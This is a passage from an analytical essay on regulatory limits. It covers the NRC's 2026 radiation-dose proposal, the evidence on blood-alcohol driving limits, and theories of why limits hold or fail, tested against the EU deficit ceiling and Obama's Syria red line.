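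The timing made matters worse. Warnock feared that raising the embryo limit just as it began to restrict research would prove its critics right, and something similar happened in Japan. The 1 mSv limit had been easy for the government to meet in ordinary times, and officials switched to a larger number when it became hard to meet. The ICRP's system allowed this, but officials had never explained that to the people affected. A regulator who expects to need a different limit in an emergency should say so in advance, including who may invoke it and when it will end.

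### The demand for "determinate" limits

Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed on 23 May 2025, instead criticized the American system as too strict. *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the order said LNT and ALARA "lack sound scientific basis" and produce irrational results, such as making plants guard against doses below natural levels. The order told the NRC to reconsider both and to consider "determinate radiation limits" in their place.

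Under a determinate limit, like the one for skin burns, an operator would check that doses were below the number and would have no duty to reduce them further. To set such a limit for cancer, the NRC would need a level known to be safe, and in its July 2026 proposal it concluded that the science does not support one. Applying the order's logic could even have tightened the rules. If the highest plausible threshold is 10 mSv, a limit set safely below it would be less than a fifth of the annual dose now allowed for an American worker.

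The NRC did agree with the order about ALARA, and proposed to remove the term from its regulations. It would replace the term with a series of dose triggers, most of which already exist. A worker expected to receive more than 1 mSv a year must have radiation training, and above 5 mSv the employer must monitor that worker's dose. For public doses, the trigger is the 0.25 mSv (25 millirem) level described in the first section. Above that level, operators could compare the cost of a dose reduction with the $5,200 price and decline to make the reduction if it cost more.

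The 0.25 mSv trigger doesn't follow from the model. If risk is proportional to dose, avoiding a person-rem is worth the same whether individual doses are high or low. A $1,000 filter that spared 10,000 neighbours 0.01 mSv each would avoid 10 person-rem, worth $52,000 at the NRC's price, but if the neighbours' doses were below the trigger, nobody would have to do this calculation. The NRC defends the trigger on practical grounds. Operators calculate public doses for a hypothetical person who lives and eats in the worst place, so real doses are lower, and other rules already control releases. Those are fair reasons for saving paperwork, but they give no reason to think the lower doses are harmless.

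The dose limits would keep their present values. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said in a press release that "we're raising the standard for regulatory clarity, not lowering the standard for safety" (NRC, 2026). But a worker could receive up to 100 mSv in one year if the five-year average stayed within the limit, and operators could apply for higher public limits case by case. The separate ceiling on radioactive releases would rise from 0.1 to 0.25 mSv a year. The NRC calculates that, for someone exposed at the ceiling for 70 years, the added risk of fatal cancer would rise from about 0.04 to 0.09 per cent.

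### Supporters and critics

Supporters of the change agree with Emily Caffrey that the word "reasonable" got lost. The American Nuclear Society, a professional body, argues that the resulting drive to minimise doses can do more harm than good. It reasons that money spent on avoiding trivial doses can't be spent on larger dangers, and that if this spending makes nuclear power too expensive, other energy sources with their own risks will replace it. According to *As Trump boosts nuclear power* (McDermott, 2026), Nieh expects little change at large existing plants but thinks clearer requirements could help companies designing small reactors move faster. A 2025 Idaho National Laboratory report went further than the NRC by also recommending higher dose limits.

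The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, sees no technical or practical basis for changing the use of LNT or ALARA and says political pressure produced the proposal. The sequence of events gives this some support. In 2021 the NRC told the petitioners that ALARA required only reasonable measures. It now says this is still true but that the duty has not worked as intended in practice. The NRC could have kept ALARA and enforced the $5,200 price. It considered issuing a clarification but decided that this would not produce a lasting change in behaviour. That may be right, since operators have long paid more than the official price, but the NRC's new system would depend on the same price.

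Two health physicists interviewed by Nuclear News had mixed views. Amir Bahadori thought the response to the order was broadly consistent with current science, but noted that it left out key studies supporting LNT. He added that very low release limits make it easy to rebut claims that nuclear plants harm their neighbours, and that even a small increase would weaken this defence. Nicole Martinez of Clemson University liked the graded approach but wanted individual monitoring to start at 1 mSv a year, not 5. She objected to extending the annual limit without limiting a worker's lifetime dose, and worried that employers might reward people for accepting more. She was also not convinced that the proposal removes subjectivity, since some changes might only introduce "a different type".

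The expected savings are modest. The NRC estimates them at about $10.5 million a year, with $9.53 million going to industry and the rest to federal and state regulators. At $5,200 per person-rem, a nationwide dose increase of about 2,000 person-rem a year would cancel them out. Bahadori called the savings "quite small" and thought that workers might demand higher pay if their doses rose even slightly. Any larger benefit would have to come from reactors that companies would not otherwise build, and the NRC has not estimated that benefit.

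The NRC also says in its press release that the limits are set well below levels associated with known health effects. This is true of burns and other injuries with a threshold, but for cancer it fits poorly with the NRC's own proposal, which finds no such level, and with INWORKS, which found extra deaths among workers whose career doses totaled less than 100 mSv. A worker at the American limit would reach 100 mSv in two years. More accurately, the limits hold the risk to a level that regulators have judged tolerable, and ALARA has usually kept it far lower.

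### Where the rule stands

The proposal was still not final in early December 2026, although the executive order had set the NRC a deadline of 23 November for final rules. The NRC published the proposal on 15 July and took comments until 31 August (Holland & Knight, 2026). In September, Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), which follows the NRC's published schedule, listed 17 February 2027 as the planned date for the final rule. The first major change to reactor regulations that the NRC completed under the order, in October, concerned the use of government test data in licence applications (*NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing*, 2026).

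McGuire, writing for the alliance, which promotes nuclear power, reports that it supports keeping the LNT model but has concerns about other parts of the proposal. The Department of Energy has already dropped ALARA from the rules for its own reactors without a public rulemaking. Until the NRC issues a final rule, commercial plants, hospitals and other licence holders must still keep doses as low as reasonably achievable.

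## Turning a rising risk into an offence: blood-alcohol limits

A driver's risk of crashing rises with blood alcohol, much as the risk of cancer rises with radiation dose. But driving above the limit is a crime, so the police need a numerical limit whose breach they can prove in court. Governments have also changed the limit many times, so researchers can measure the effects of changing it.

### Making the number the offence

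Early drink-driving laws used a standard that required prosecutors to prove alcohol had made the driver unfit to drive. They often relied on an officer's account of slurred speech or an unsteady walk. The driver could answer that he was tired, or that he could hold his drink. A blood test helped the prosecution, but the two sides could still argue about how that much alcohol had affected that particular driver.

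A per se offence (Latin for "in itself") removes that argument by making it a crime to drive with a stated amount of alcohol in the blood, whether or not the driver is impaired. Utah's statute, reproduced in *Evaluation of Utah's .05 BAC Per Se Law* (Thomas, Blomberg and colleagues, 2022), sets the amount at 0.05. It also covers anyone who reaches 0.05 in a test taken after the drive, so a driver can't defend himself by claiming that his last drink had not yet reached his blood when he was driving.

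Utah kept the older offence, so police can still charge someone below 0.05 who is incapable of driving safely. This standard can only tighten the limit, just as the engineer could close the bridge early but not reopen it. Officers still use judgement about whom to test. They need a reason to suspect the driver, and normally further evidence, such as a failed coordination test, before making an arrest.

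### The risk curve

Suppose 5 per cent of drivers in crashes had been drinking. We can conclude little about the risk from drinking until we know what share of drivers who did not crash had also been drinking. Case-control studies compare the two groups by testing drivers who crash and drivers who pass the same places at similar times.

Robert Borkenstein of Indiana University led the first large study of this kind in Grand Rapids, Michigan, in 1962 and 1963. His team breath-tested drivers involved in the city's accidents. For comparison, they picked about 2,000 earlier accidents at random, returned to each place at the same hour and day of the week, and stopped four passing drivers. *Alcohol and Road Accidents* (Allsop, 1966) reprinted the counts. The last column below gives the ratio of accident drivers to comparison drivers in each row, divided by the ratio in the top row.

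| Blood alcohol (per cent) | Accident drivers | Comparison drivers | Relative odds of an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.01 | 4,992 | 6,756 | 1.0 |
| 0.01 to 0.049 | 406 | 589 | 0.9 |
| 0.05 to 0.079 | 132 | 132 | 1.4 |
| 0.08 to 0.109 | 132 | 69 | 2.6 |
| 0.11 and above | 323 | 44 | 9.9 |

The dip in the second row may reflect how often those drivers drink, so it does not show that a little alcohol makes people drive better. Allsop found that frequent drinkers had fewer accidents than people who seldom drank. Frequent drinkers are also more likely to have some alcohol in their blood on any given day, which could hide a small increase in risk.

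When the researchers compared each 0.01 band with the lowest one, the increase in risk first became statistically significant at 0.08. Britain adopted a limit of 0.08 in 1967. The level at which a study first detects an increase depends partly on how many drivers it tests, so this result does not make 0.08 a natural boundary. A larger study might have detected the increase at 0.06.

In two later American studies, researchers matched drivers more closely by returning exactly a week after each crash to find two comparison drivers. *Crash Risk of Alcohol Involved Driving* (Blomberg, Peck and colleagues, 2005) covered 2,871 crashes in Long Beach, California, and Fort Lauderdale, Florida. After adjustment, the risk of a crash was 1.38 times a sober driver's at 0.05 and 2.69 times at 0.08. *Drug and Alcohol Crash Risk* (Compton and Berning, 2015) reports higher risks from a similar study in Virginia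 Beach: 1.2 times a sober driver's at 0.03, 2.1 at 0.05, 3.9 at 0.08, 5.6 at 0.10 and 12 at 0.15.

None of these curves jumps at a legal limit. In Virginia Beach, the relative risk rose by 0.6 between 0.06 and 0.07, by 0.7 between 0.07 and 0.08, and by 0.8 between 0.08 and 0.09. But those figures come from a smooth formula fitted to the data, which can't show a sudden jump, so the raw Grand Rapids counts are a better check. There, the relative odds rise steadily from 1.1 just below 0.05 to 1.9 just above 0.08. They fluctuate at higher levels, where each band contains only a handful of comparison drivers.

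The evidence is thinnest in the range that legislatures now argue about. In Virginia Beach, only 18 crash drivers and 23 comparison drivers had readings from 0.05 up to 0.08. These counts imply about 1.6 times a sober driver's odds of a crash, a difference that could be due to chance. The estimate that risk doubles at 0.05 therefore depends heavily on the shape of the fitted curve. Still, all three studies point to an increase in this range, and the risk of death seems to rise faster than the risk of a crash. One estimate is that each extra 0.02 multiplies the odds of a fatal injury by 1.74, which would make them about four times a sober driver's at 0.05 and nine times at 0.08.

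### How the limit came down

Norway introduced the first legal blood-alcohol limit for drivers in 1936. Early American laws used a driver's blood-alcohol level only as evidence. In 1939 Indiana allowed courts to presume that a driver with a level of 0.15 percent was under the influence, and 0.10 later became the usual threshold. As breath tests improved, states made driving at or above the limit an offence in itself. Utah became the first state to lower its limit from 0.10 to 0.08, in 1983, but only nine others had done so by January 1994.

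Congress then sped up adoption with a law passed in 2000, under which any state without a 0.08 limit by 2004 would begin to lose federal funds for building highways. All 50 states had one by the deadline. A state that feared losing trade to its neighbours no longer had to worry about acting alone. Thomas and colleagues cite a review of 14 American studies in which lowering the limit from 0.10 to 0.08 reduced alcohol-related crashes, injuries or deaths by 5 to 16 per cent.

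Most of Europe set limits below 0.08. By 2018, only England, Wales and Malta still had a general limit of 0.08, according to *An evaluation of the effects of lowering blood alcohol concentration limits* (Haghpanahan, Lewsey and colleagues, 2018). The European Commission recommends 0.05.

### Utah

In March 2017, Utah's legislature voted for a blood-alcohol limit of 0.05, which took effect on 30 December 2018. One senator tried to postpone it until three other states had passed the same law, but his bill failed.

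Thomas and colleagues evaluated the change for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency. From 2016, the last full year before the vote, to 2019, Utah's rate of fatal crashes fell by 19.8 per cent, against 5.6 per cent in the rest of the country. NHTSA's *Utah’s .05% Law Shows Promise to Save Lives, Improve Road Safety* concluded that the law had saved lives. These are the rates per 100 million vehicle miles:

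| | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utah | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Rest of the US | 1.08 | 1.08 | 1.06 | 1.02 |

Most of the fall in Utah's rate came before the limit changed. From 2018 to 2019, the rate fell by about 4 per cent both in Utah and elsewhere. Thomas and colleagues suggest that the vote and the news coverage changed people's behaviour early. A 2018 survey gives this some support, since about 27 per cent of drinkers in Utah already thought the limit was 0.05.

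But early publicity can't explain why most of the decline was in crashes without a drinking driver. Utah had 34 fewer fatal crashes in 2019 than in 2016, and by NHTSA's estimates, crashes without a drinking driver accounted for about 27 of the 34. Fatal crashes with a driver at 0.05 or above did fall from about 54 in 2018 to 41 in 2019. That is encouraging, but numbers this small vary a lot by chance, and there were only 34 such crashes in 2012.

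The evaluation also used monthly records of all crashes, including minor ones. In the first year of the new limit, the share of crash drivers with a recorded level of 0.05 or more was 22.5 per cent lower than expected from earlier trends. However, 97 per cent of the drivers in these records had no alcohol reading, so a change in how often police recorded readings could have affected the result.

The American Beverage Institute, a trade group, accused NHTSA of "cherry picking". In Insurance Journal's *Fewer Crashes After Utah Sets Nation’s Strictest DUI Law, Study Shows* (2022), the institute's spokesman said that more than thirty other states had also seen a drop in alcohol-related deaths since 2016, and that three small states had done better than Utah without changing their limits.

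The evaluation stopped at the end of 2019 because the pandemic made 2020 unusual. R Street Institute's *Will Cutting the BAC Limit to .05 Really Make Our Roads Safer?* points out that deaths rose afterwards and criticises the law's supporters for ignoring this. The Utah Department of Public Safety's *Report on Utah's 0.05 BAC Law* (2024) counts 27 alcohol-related deaths in 2019, 48 in 2020, 61 in 2021, 67 in 2022 and 47 in 2023.

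This is a fair complaint about relying on one good year, but it doesn't show that the law failed. The state began requiring alcohol readings on crash reports in 2020, so its count of alcohol-related deaths for 2019 is probably too low. NHTSA, which estimates missing readings, put the number at 43. The state also lowered its threshold for counting a death as alcohol-related from 0.08 to 0.05, which makes later years look worse than those before 2019. And total deaths on Utah's roads rose by a third between 2019 and 2021, so something other than the alcohol limit probably contributed to the increase.

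The feared surge in arrests did not happen. Police made 8,828 alcohol-related arrests of adult drivers in 2016 and 8,512 in 2019, although the 2019 figure was about 6 per cent higher than in 2018. In the year to June 2020, about one in ten arrested drivers with a recorded reading had a level between 0.05 and 0.08.

### Scotland

Scotland lowered its limit from 0.08 to 0.05 on 5 December 2014, while England and Wales kept theirs at 0.08. Haghpanahan and colleagues used this difference as a natural experiment, comparing weekly accident rates on both sides of the border from 2013 to 2016 and allowing for seasons, existing trends, traffic and the kinds of driver involved.

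They estimated no change in Scotland's accident rate, with a margin of error from a 4 per cent fall to a 6 per cent rise. The rate in England and Wales fell by 6 per cent over the same period. Single-vehicle accidents at night, which more often involve alcohol, did not fall in Scotland either.

The results also show why a comparison group matters. The number of serious and fatal accidents in Scotland was about 10 per cent lower after the change, though the margin of error just included no difference. The number was also 10 per cent lower in England and Wales, where the limit stayed the same. A study of Scotland alone might have attributed some of the difference there to the new limit.

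### Enforcement and publicity

Haghpanahan and colleagues think weak enforcement, fading publicity or both are the most likely reasons for Scotland's result. The police did not introduce random breath tests, and the government did not keep up its initial advertising. A driver who never expects to be tested has little reason to drink less when the limit drops from 0.08 to 0.05.

Earlier European evidence partly supports this explanation. In a study of 15 countries, a limit of 0.05 or lower was associated with 7.4 per cent fewer deaths per distance driven, but the difference fell to 4.3 per cent and was no longer statistically significant once the researcher controlled for random breath testing. The explanation fits the evidence from two Australian states less well. Fatal accidents fell by 8 per cent in New South Wales and 18 per cent in Queensland after those states moved to 0.05 in the early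 1980s, before they had random testing.

Utah ran no major campaign for its new limit either. The state said enforcement would continue as usual. But the 21 months between the vote and the start date gave the press time to cover the dispute, and opponents placed advertisements warning tourists that they might "leave on probation". By 2019, 54 per cent of Utah's drinkers knew the correct limit, up from 31 per cent the year before. About 22 per cent said they had changed their behaviour, most often by arranging a way home before going out.

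Utah police also worked more overtime shifts against impaired driving, 6,536 in the 2019 fiscal year, up from 4,274 in 2016, though the state says the new law was not the reason. These extra patrols may help explain why Utah seems to have done better than Scotland. They also make it harder to tell how much the lower limit helped, since some of the improvement might have happened even if the limit had stayed at 0.08.

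The Scottish study is the stronger of the two because it had a well-matched comparison group and two years of data after the change. It rules out large benefits from lowering the limit alone, at least where drink-driving has already become less common. It doesn't show that a lower limit would fail if combined with frequent testing, so a government that wants to lower its limit should budget for testing too.

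### Different drivers and faulty readings

The same amount of alcohol affects people differently. Zador, Krawchuk and Voas (2000) estimated that a blood-alcohol level of 0.09 multiplies the risk of a fatal injury in a single-vehicle crash by 11 for drivers aged 35 and over, but by 52 for men aged 16 to 20. A single limit will therefore be over-inclusive for some drivers and under-inclusive for others. Legislatures can reduce this problem with a more detailed rule. Utah, for example, forbids drivers under 21 to have any measurable alcohol in their bodies.

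An exception for experienced drinkers would be harder to justify. They had fewer accidents in the Grand Rapids study, but above 0.11 their advantage was no longer statistically detectable. An exception would also bring back arguments about how well a driver tolerates alcohol, which the per se offence was meant to end.

With a per se offence, the dispute in court is about whether the test was accurate, rather than whether the driver was impaired. A breath test measures alcohol in the breath, and early machines converted this to blood alcohol by assuming that blood holds 2,100 times as much. The true ratio varies. If a driver's blood holds only 1,900 times as much, a true blood-alcohol level of 0.075 gives a reading of 0.083. Utah avoids this dispute by setting a separate limit for breath, at 0.05 grams per 210 litres, so the measurement doesn't have to be converted.

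Instruments still make errors, so some police forces leave an allowance above the limit. In England and Wales the limit is 35 micrograms of alcohol per 100 millilitres of breath, but police normally do not prosecute below 40. Suppose, for illustration, that readings scatter around the true value with a standard deviation of 2 micrograms. A driver at exactly 35 would read above the limit half the time, but would reach 40 only about once in 160 tests. But a driver whose true level is 38 would also avoid prosecution about five times in six.

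As with the closed bridge, a small risk can justify the rule, but a court needs strong proof that the driver broke it. This allowance protects the accused, unlike a safety margin, which protects the public. Raising the limit to 40 would not remove the need for it, because a reading of 41 would then be as doubtful as a reading of 36 is now. But if drivers learn about the allowance, some will treat 40 as the real limit, so it should be no larger than the instrument's errors require.

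### Objections to a lower limit

Civil-liberty critics complain that a 0.05 limit makes criminals of people who have had one or two drinks and may have driven well. Drivers also can't feel the difference between 0.049 and 0.051. Supporters reply that the offence is exposing other people to a risk, and that anyone unsure of their level can take a taxi. The Utah Department of Public Safety says the main aim is to separate drinking from driving altogether, so it does not want people to calculate how much they can drink.

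The reply justifies a ban but not necessarily a criminal record. The R Street Institute, which favours limited government, suggests a smaller penalty or a civil fine for drivers with blood-alcohol levels from 0.05 to 0.07. That would meet Kolber's objection to sudden jumps in punishment, because the penalty would rise more gradually, as the risk does. But a fine might deter fewer people, and neither the Utah nor the Scottish evaluation tested one.

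R Street Institute also argues that a lower limit targets the wrong drivers, since half of the drunk drivers in fatal crashes are at 0.15 or above. According to NHTSA, about 10,900 Americans died outside Utah in 2019 in crashes involving a driver at 0.05 or more, and the highest level among the drivers was below 0.08 in only about 825 of those deaths. Yet Thomas and colleagues cite one estimate that a national limit of 0.05 would save 1,790 lives a year.

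Both figures can be right only if the lower limit also changes the behaviour of people who would otherwise have driven at 0.08 or more. That is possible, because someone who leaves the car at home can't drive at 0.15 later in the evening. The case for 0.05 depends mainly on this wider deterrence. In Utah's monthly records, the share of crash drivers at 0.15 or above fell by about as much as the share at 0.05 or above. But most of the readings in those records are missing, and Scotland saw no such benefit.

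The hospitality industry says that a 0.05 limit brings negligible safety gains and significant costs to its business. According to Route Fifty's *The Strict Drunk Driving Law That Could Become a Model* (2022), the American Beverage Institute argues that a driver over 65, or one using a hands-free phone, is more impaired than someone at 0.05. Even if this is true, it shows only that the law tolerates other risks, not that driving at 0.05 is safe. It may be a reason to restrict phone calls while driving.

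The economic damage seems to have been small. Utah's alcohol sales and its tax revenue from restaurants and hotels kept growing after the change, although the evaluation did not test whether they would have grown faster under the old limit. Alcohol sales per person in bars and restaurants fell by 0.7 per cent in Scotland and rose by 0.7 per cent in England and Wales.

### Proposals for 0.05 and below

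Since 2013, the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, has urged states to adopt a 0.05 limit. In the decade before Utah's evaluation, legislators in Delaware, New York, Oregon, Hawaii and Washington proposed bills to adopt it. *June 2026 Impaired Driving Campaign 0.05 Resources and Tools* (2026), from the American motoring association AAA, directs readers to the Utah evaluation and to a guide to opponents' arguments.

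Singapore's proposed limit of 0.03 raises the question of where the reductions should end. Since the risk curve has no step, the argument for lowering the limit from 0.08 to 0.05, that risk is lower there, also supports lowering it again. Some practical reasons for stopping at 0.05 are that it is a round number, many countries already use it, and the evidence of extra risk is weaker below it. The Virginia Beach study found no detectable increase in crashes among drivers with some alcohol in their blood but less than 0.05, compared with sober drivers. The case for 0.03 therefore depends even more on deterring people who would otherwise drive at much higher levels.

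## Testing whether a proposed limit will hold

A limit holds if the people it binds obey it, or are punished for breaking it, until someone with the authority to change it does so openly. It has failed when people cross it and nothing happens to them, or when a government drops it because keeping it has become burdensome. A legislature that lowers its drink-driving limit from 0.08 to 0.05, and later to 0.03, hasn't lost control of the limit, because the police can still arrest drivers who exceed the current number.

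### Why a conspicuous point holds

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960), the economist Thomas Schelling considers an army retreating across open country. If it stops in the middle of a field, the enemy has no reason to think it won't fall back to the next field when pressed. If it stops at a river, both sides can see why it might make a stand there, and that it has no other obvious place to stop if it gives up the river. This gives the soldiers a reason to defend the river that they didn't have in the field.

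In haggling, someone who comes down from 60 per cent to 50 can plausibly refuse to go further, but if they accept 49, the other side will expect more concessions. Schelling thinks a stopping place needs some feature that sets it apart from its neighbours, so that its defender can ask, "If not here, where?" This partly answers the sorites problem. One more day or one more unit may matter very little in itself, but a step past a conspicuous point changes what everyone expects next.

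Schelling's best example is poison gas, which Germany and the Western Allies did not use against each other in the Second World War, although Japan used it in China. Both sides could understand "no gas" without negotiating, whereas "some gas" would have raised questions about how much, where and against whom. Enemies who weren't talking could hardly have settled on the same partial limit, even though some partial limits might have been sensible.

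A point can be conspicuous without being fair or well placed. Schelling says that even a poor signal may work if nobody can see a better one. He also says his analysis shows where to look for an agreement, but not how likely one is.

A limit can hold without an outside enforcer only if the breaker loses more than they gain by breaking it. *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (Myerson 2009) gives an example with two rivals. If both respect a limit today, each gets 3. If only one breaks it, the breaker gets 5 and the other gets nothing, and if both break it, each gets 2. If they met only once, each would do better to break the limit whatever the other did. But they will meet again tomorrow, when each gets 5 if they trust each other and only 2 if they don't. If a breach today would destroy that trust, the breaker gains 2 now (5 − 3) and loses 3 later (5 − 2), so both respect the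 limit. If a lone breaker got 7 today instead of 5, the gain would be 4 and the limit would fail. The rivals must also agree on what counts as a breach, which is easier if the line is conspicuous.

### How one step leads to another

In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, the legal scholar Eugene Volokh (2003) defines a slippery slope as a case where one decision makes it materially more likely that other people will later make a decision you oppose. He then asks how this could happen, since the voters who accepted the first step could refuse the second.

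A limit can fail because the first step makes the second cheaper. Volokh imagines a city considering cameras on its street lamps. Of its voters, 20 per cent want no cameras, 20 per cent want cameras without face recognition, and 60 per cent want cameras with it. But 30 per cent of each pro-camera group think any scheme would cost too much, and a proposal needs 55 per cent to pass. Cameras with face recognition would fail at the start, with 42 per cent (70 per cent of 60). Plain cameras would pass with 56 per cent (14 + 42). Once they are up, adding face recognition costs nothing extra, so the cost objections disappear and it passes with 60 per cent. By supporting plain cameras, voters who opposed face recognition helped to bring it about, even though nobody changed their mind about surveillance.

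A new law can also change people's opinions. Voters who have never studied a drug may reasonably take a ban as evidence that it is dangerous, and they may take legal permission as evidence that something is acceptable. A new law also changes which options look extreme. In an experiment that Volokh describes, half the participants preferred a mid-range camera to a cheap one. When the experimenters added an expensive model, people favoured the mid-range camera over the cheap one by more than two and a half to one. Similarly, if 28 days became the limit for embryo research, 42 days might look moderate next to a proposal for 56.

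Other slopes depend on who pays attention or who has power. Most voters ignore small changes, so a committed minority can win a series of them. The blogger Scott Alexander describes a more extreme case in *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*. Someone offers Gandhi a million dollars for each pill he takes, and each pill makes him 1 per cent less reluctant to murder. He decides five pills would be safe. But after taking them he cares slightly less about murder, and he may think another five would be safe too. Alexander suggests that Gandhi should give his most valuable possessions to a friend, who will destroy them if Gandhi takes more than five pills.

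The slope argument is weak when nothing relevant changes between the two decisions. Suppose 30 per cent of voters want no cameras, 40 per cent want plain ones and 30 per cent want face recognition, and everyone prefers the middle option to the opposite extreme. The moderates can vote with one side to install cameras and with the other to stop there. Volokh therefore advises anyone who warns of a slope to explain how the first decision would lead to the second. In *Once You Start Using Slippery Slope Arguments*, the philosopher David Enoch objects that slope arguments assume people are bad at keeping to distinctions. If they are, they will also be bad at distinguishing good slope arguments from bad ones, and so should not use them at all. Following Volokh's advice helps with this objection because it gives people a specific mechanism to check.

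If Parliament allowed embryo research up to day 28, laboratories would learn to keep older embryos alive, which would make a later extension easier to use. But donated tissue becomes easier to obtain after day 28, so scientists would have less need for embryos and less reason to seek a further extension. Refusing any extension is also risky because, as Volokh notes, blocking a modest change can sometimes anger the public into demanding a larger one.

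### Why a limit looks wrong on the day it binds

Whoever sets a limit may be the most tempted to abandon it. Kydland and Prescott (1977) explain why in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, using houses on a flood plain. Suppose, with invented figures, that the location is worth £8 million to the buyers, and that floods would do £30 million of damage unless the government built a £10 million levee. It would be best if nobody built there, since the levee costs more than the location is worth. The government therefore announces that it will never build one. But once the houses are up, £10 million would prevent £30 million of damage, so a sensible government would build the levee, and the buyers, foreseeing this, move in despite the announcement.

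The government in this example is well informed and wants what is best for the public. It makes the best decision available at each stage, yet the result is worse than if it had been unable to change its mind. Kydland and Prescott propose a rule that removes the later choice, such as a law against building on the flood plain.

*The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) shows that sincerity does not solve the problem. In its thought experiment, a billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight, you intend to drink a toxin the next afternoon. The toxin would make you ill for a day. A brain scanner will check your intention, and the billionaire will pay you in the morning whether or not you later drink the toxin. By the afternoon you would have no reason to drink it. You know this at midnight, so it is very hard to form the intention at all. You could give yourself a reason by arranging a penalty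 for not drinking, such as giving all your money to a political party you dislike, but the billionaire's contract forbids such arrangements.

A government that announces a limit is in a similar position. It gains public trust, or deters an enemy, as soon as people believe the announcement. By the time the limit binds, the government already has those benefits and must give something up to keep its word. Concern for its reputation can help it do so. In Myerson's example, a government that builds one levee will encourage people to build on other flood plains. Reputation helps less if the case looks unique or the official is about to leave office.

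### Five tests

This theory suggests five questions to ask about a proposed limit:

1. Is it at or near a landmark, so that its defenders can explain why they stop there?
2. Can an outsider check whether someone has crossed it?
3. What does it cost to obey when it is adopted, and what will it cost later?
4. Who can change it, and how?
5. What happens to someone who breaks it?

The three established limits score as follows:

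| Test | 14-day embryo limit | Radiation dose limits | Blood-alcohol limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark | Strong: the primitive streak | Weak: natural background radiation, for the public limit only | None, only round numbers |
| Outside check | Strong: dates in laboratory records | Good for monitored workers; operators calculate public doses | Strong: breath and blood tests |
| Cost when adopted | Almost none | Low for most workers | Modest: a taxi or fewer drinks |
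| Cost later | Higher since 2016 | Low normally, very high after an accident | About the same |
| Who can change it | Parliament, by amending an Act | In the US, the NRC, after public comment | Legislatures |
| Penalty | Criminal prosecution | Fines or loss of a licence | Arrest and conviction |

But these limits have all held, and limits that failed may have passed some of the same tests, so we need to compare the two.

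### The 3 per cent deficit ceiling

The European Union's ceiling on government deficits, 3 per cent of gross domestic product, began in the French finance ministry in 1981, according to ENSAE's *Economy Finance Breakfast with Guy Abeille*. Abeille, then a young official there, later said that he and his colleagues thought of the number "in less than an hour" and without any theory (CounterPunch's *How Europe's Budget Straightjacket was Born*, 2014). The Maastricht Treaty of 1992 made the ceiling a condition for joining the single currency. When a journalist asked the European Commission where the number came from, a spokesperson replied that it was "not really scientific" (Bruxelles2's *The 3% bar*).

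VoxEU's *Maastricht values* sets out a rationale for the Maastricht Treaty's 3 per cent limit on government deficits, based on the treaty's reference value of 60 per cent of GDP for government debt. If the economy grows by 5 per cent a year in money terms, growth reduces a debt of 60 per cent by about 3 points a year, and a 3 per cent deficit adds them back. But if growth is only 3 per cent, the same deficit would eventually lead to a debt of 100 per cent.

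Germany, which was giving up the mark, wanted something stricter. It insisted on a further agreement, the Stability and Growth Pact, to keep deficits down after countries had joined. CVCE's *The Stability and Growth Pact* records that the German finance minister, Theo Waigel, proposed a ceiling of 1 per cent. The governments kept 3 per cent but promised in 1997 to aim for budgets close to balance, which would have left room to borrow in a recession. The Pact provided for fines, but the finance ministers had to vote for each step towards one.

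By 2003, France and Germany had both exceeded the EU's ceiling on budget deficits, and their economies were weak. The European Commission recommended moving them closer to sanctions, but in November the EU's finance ministers declined and suspended the procedure. Each country was barred from voting on its own case but could vote on the other's. The European Court of Justice annulled the suspension in 2004, but accepted that it could not force the ministers to adopt the Commission's recommendations. In 2005 the governments loosened the Stability and Growth Pact, which set out how the ceiling was enforced. Germany, which had pressed hardest for the limit, was one of the first countries to escape it, and neither Germany nor France paid a fine.

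The number remained a reference point in European politics, which shows that people can keep referring to a limit after they stop obeying it. Round numbers can fail to last even as reference points. La Grande Conversation's *Budget, l'urgence d'agir* (2026) points out that French government debt passed 40 per cent of GDP in 1992, 100 per cent in 2017 and 118 per cent in December 2025, although people had called each threshold uncrossable.

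### The red line on Syria's chemical weapons

On 20 August 2012, President Barack Obama told reporters that "a whole bunch of chemical weapons" moving around or being used in Syria's civil war would cross a red line for the United States. Washington Examiner's *Where the red line came from* cites a report that the phrase was unscripted and surprised some advisers. In Al Majalla's *Obama’s hesitation in Syria*, a writer who worked on Syria at the State Department recalls being shocked by the remark, and says that officials there, to protect American credibility, had avoided drawing any red line.

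Obama's phrase "a whole bunch" lacked what Schelling thought made the ban on gas work, because it is a version of "some gas". Intelligence agencies reported smaller chemical attacks in December 2012 and March 2013, and the United States did not respond with force. On 21 August 2013 the Syrian army fired missiles carrying sarin, a nerve agent, into opposition-held neighbourhoods near Damascus (DePetris 2023, *Reassessing Obama's Syria red line ten years later*). The attack killed 1,400 people, according to *The President Blinked* (Taddonio 2015).

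This was plainly a breach, but the president had not said what the consequences would be. *Obama's blurry red line*, in the Philadelphia Inquirer, notes that neither the international treaty on chemical weapons nor an American law on Syria authorised the United States to use force on its own. Obama asked Congress for approval but seemed unlikely to get it. On 4 September he said, "I didn't set a red line", which PolitiFact compared with what he had said the year before. He then called off the planned strikes in return for a Russian-backed promise that Syria would give up its chemical weapons.

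Middle East Forum's *What Syrian Chemical Weapons Reveal about Obama* says the president's allies hailed the deal to remove Syria's chemical weapons as a triumph of diplomacy. They had a case, since international inspectors oversaw the removal or destruction of about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and air strikes might have destroyed far less. But Syria kept using chemical weapons, so the threat failed as a limit despite what it achieved. The Japan Times (2016) said the outcome looked like "outright failure" and raised doubts about American credibility and the treaty's checks.

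### Which tests separate the survivors from the failures

| Test | Three survivors | Deficit ceiling | Syria red line | Useful for telling them apart? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark | Strong in one case | None | "No use at all" was available but not chosen | No |
| Outside check | Mostly strong | Fairly strong | Weak for small attacks | Partly |
| Cheap when adopted | Yes | Varied by country | Yes | No |
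| Cheap later | Usually | No, in a recession | No | Partly |
| Change needs someone other than those bound | Yes | No | No | Yes |
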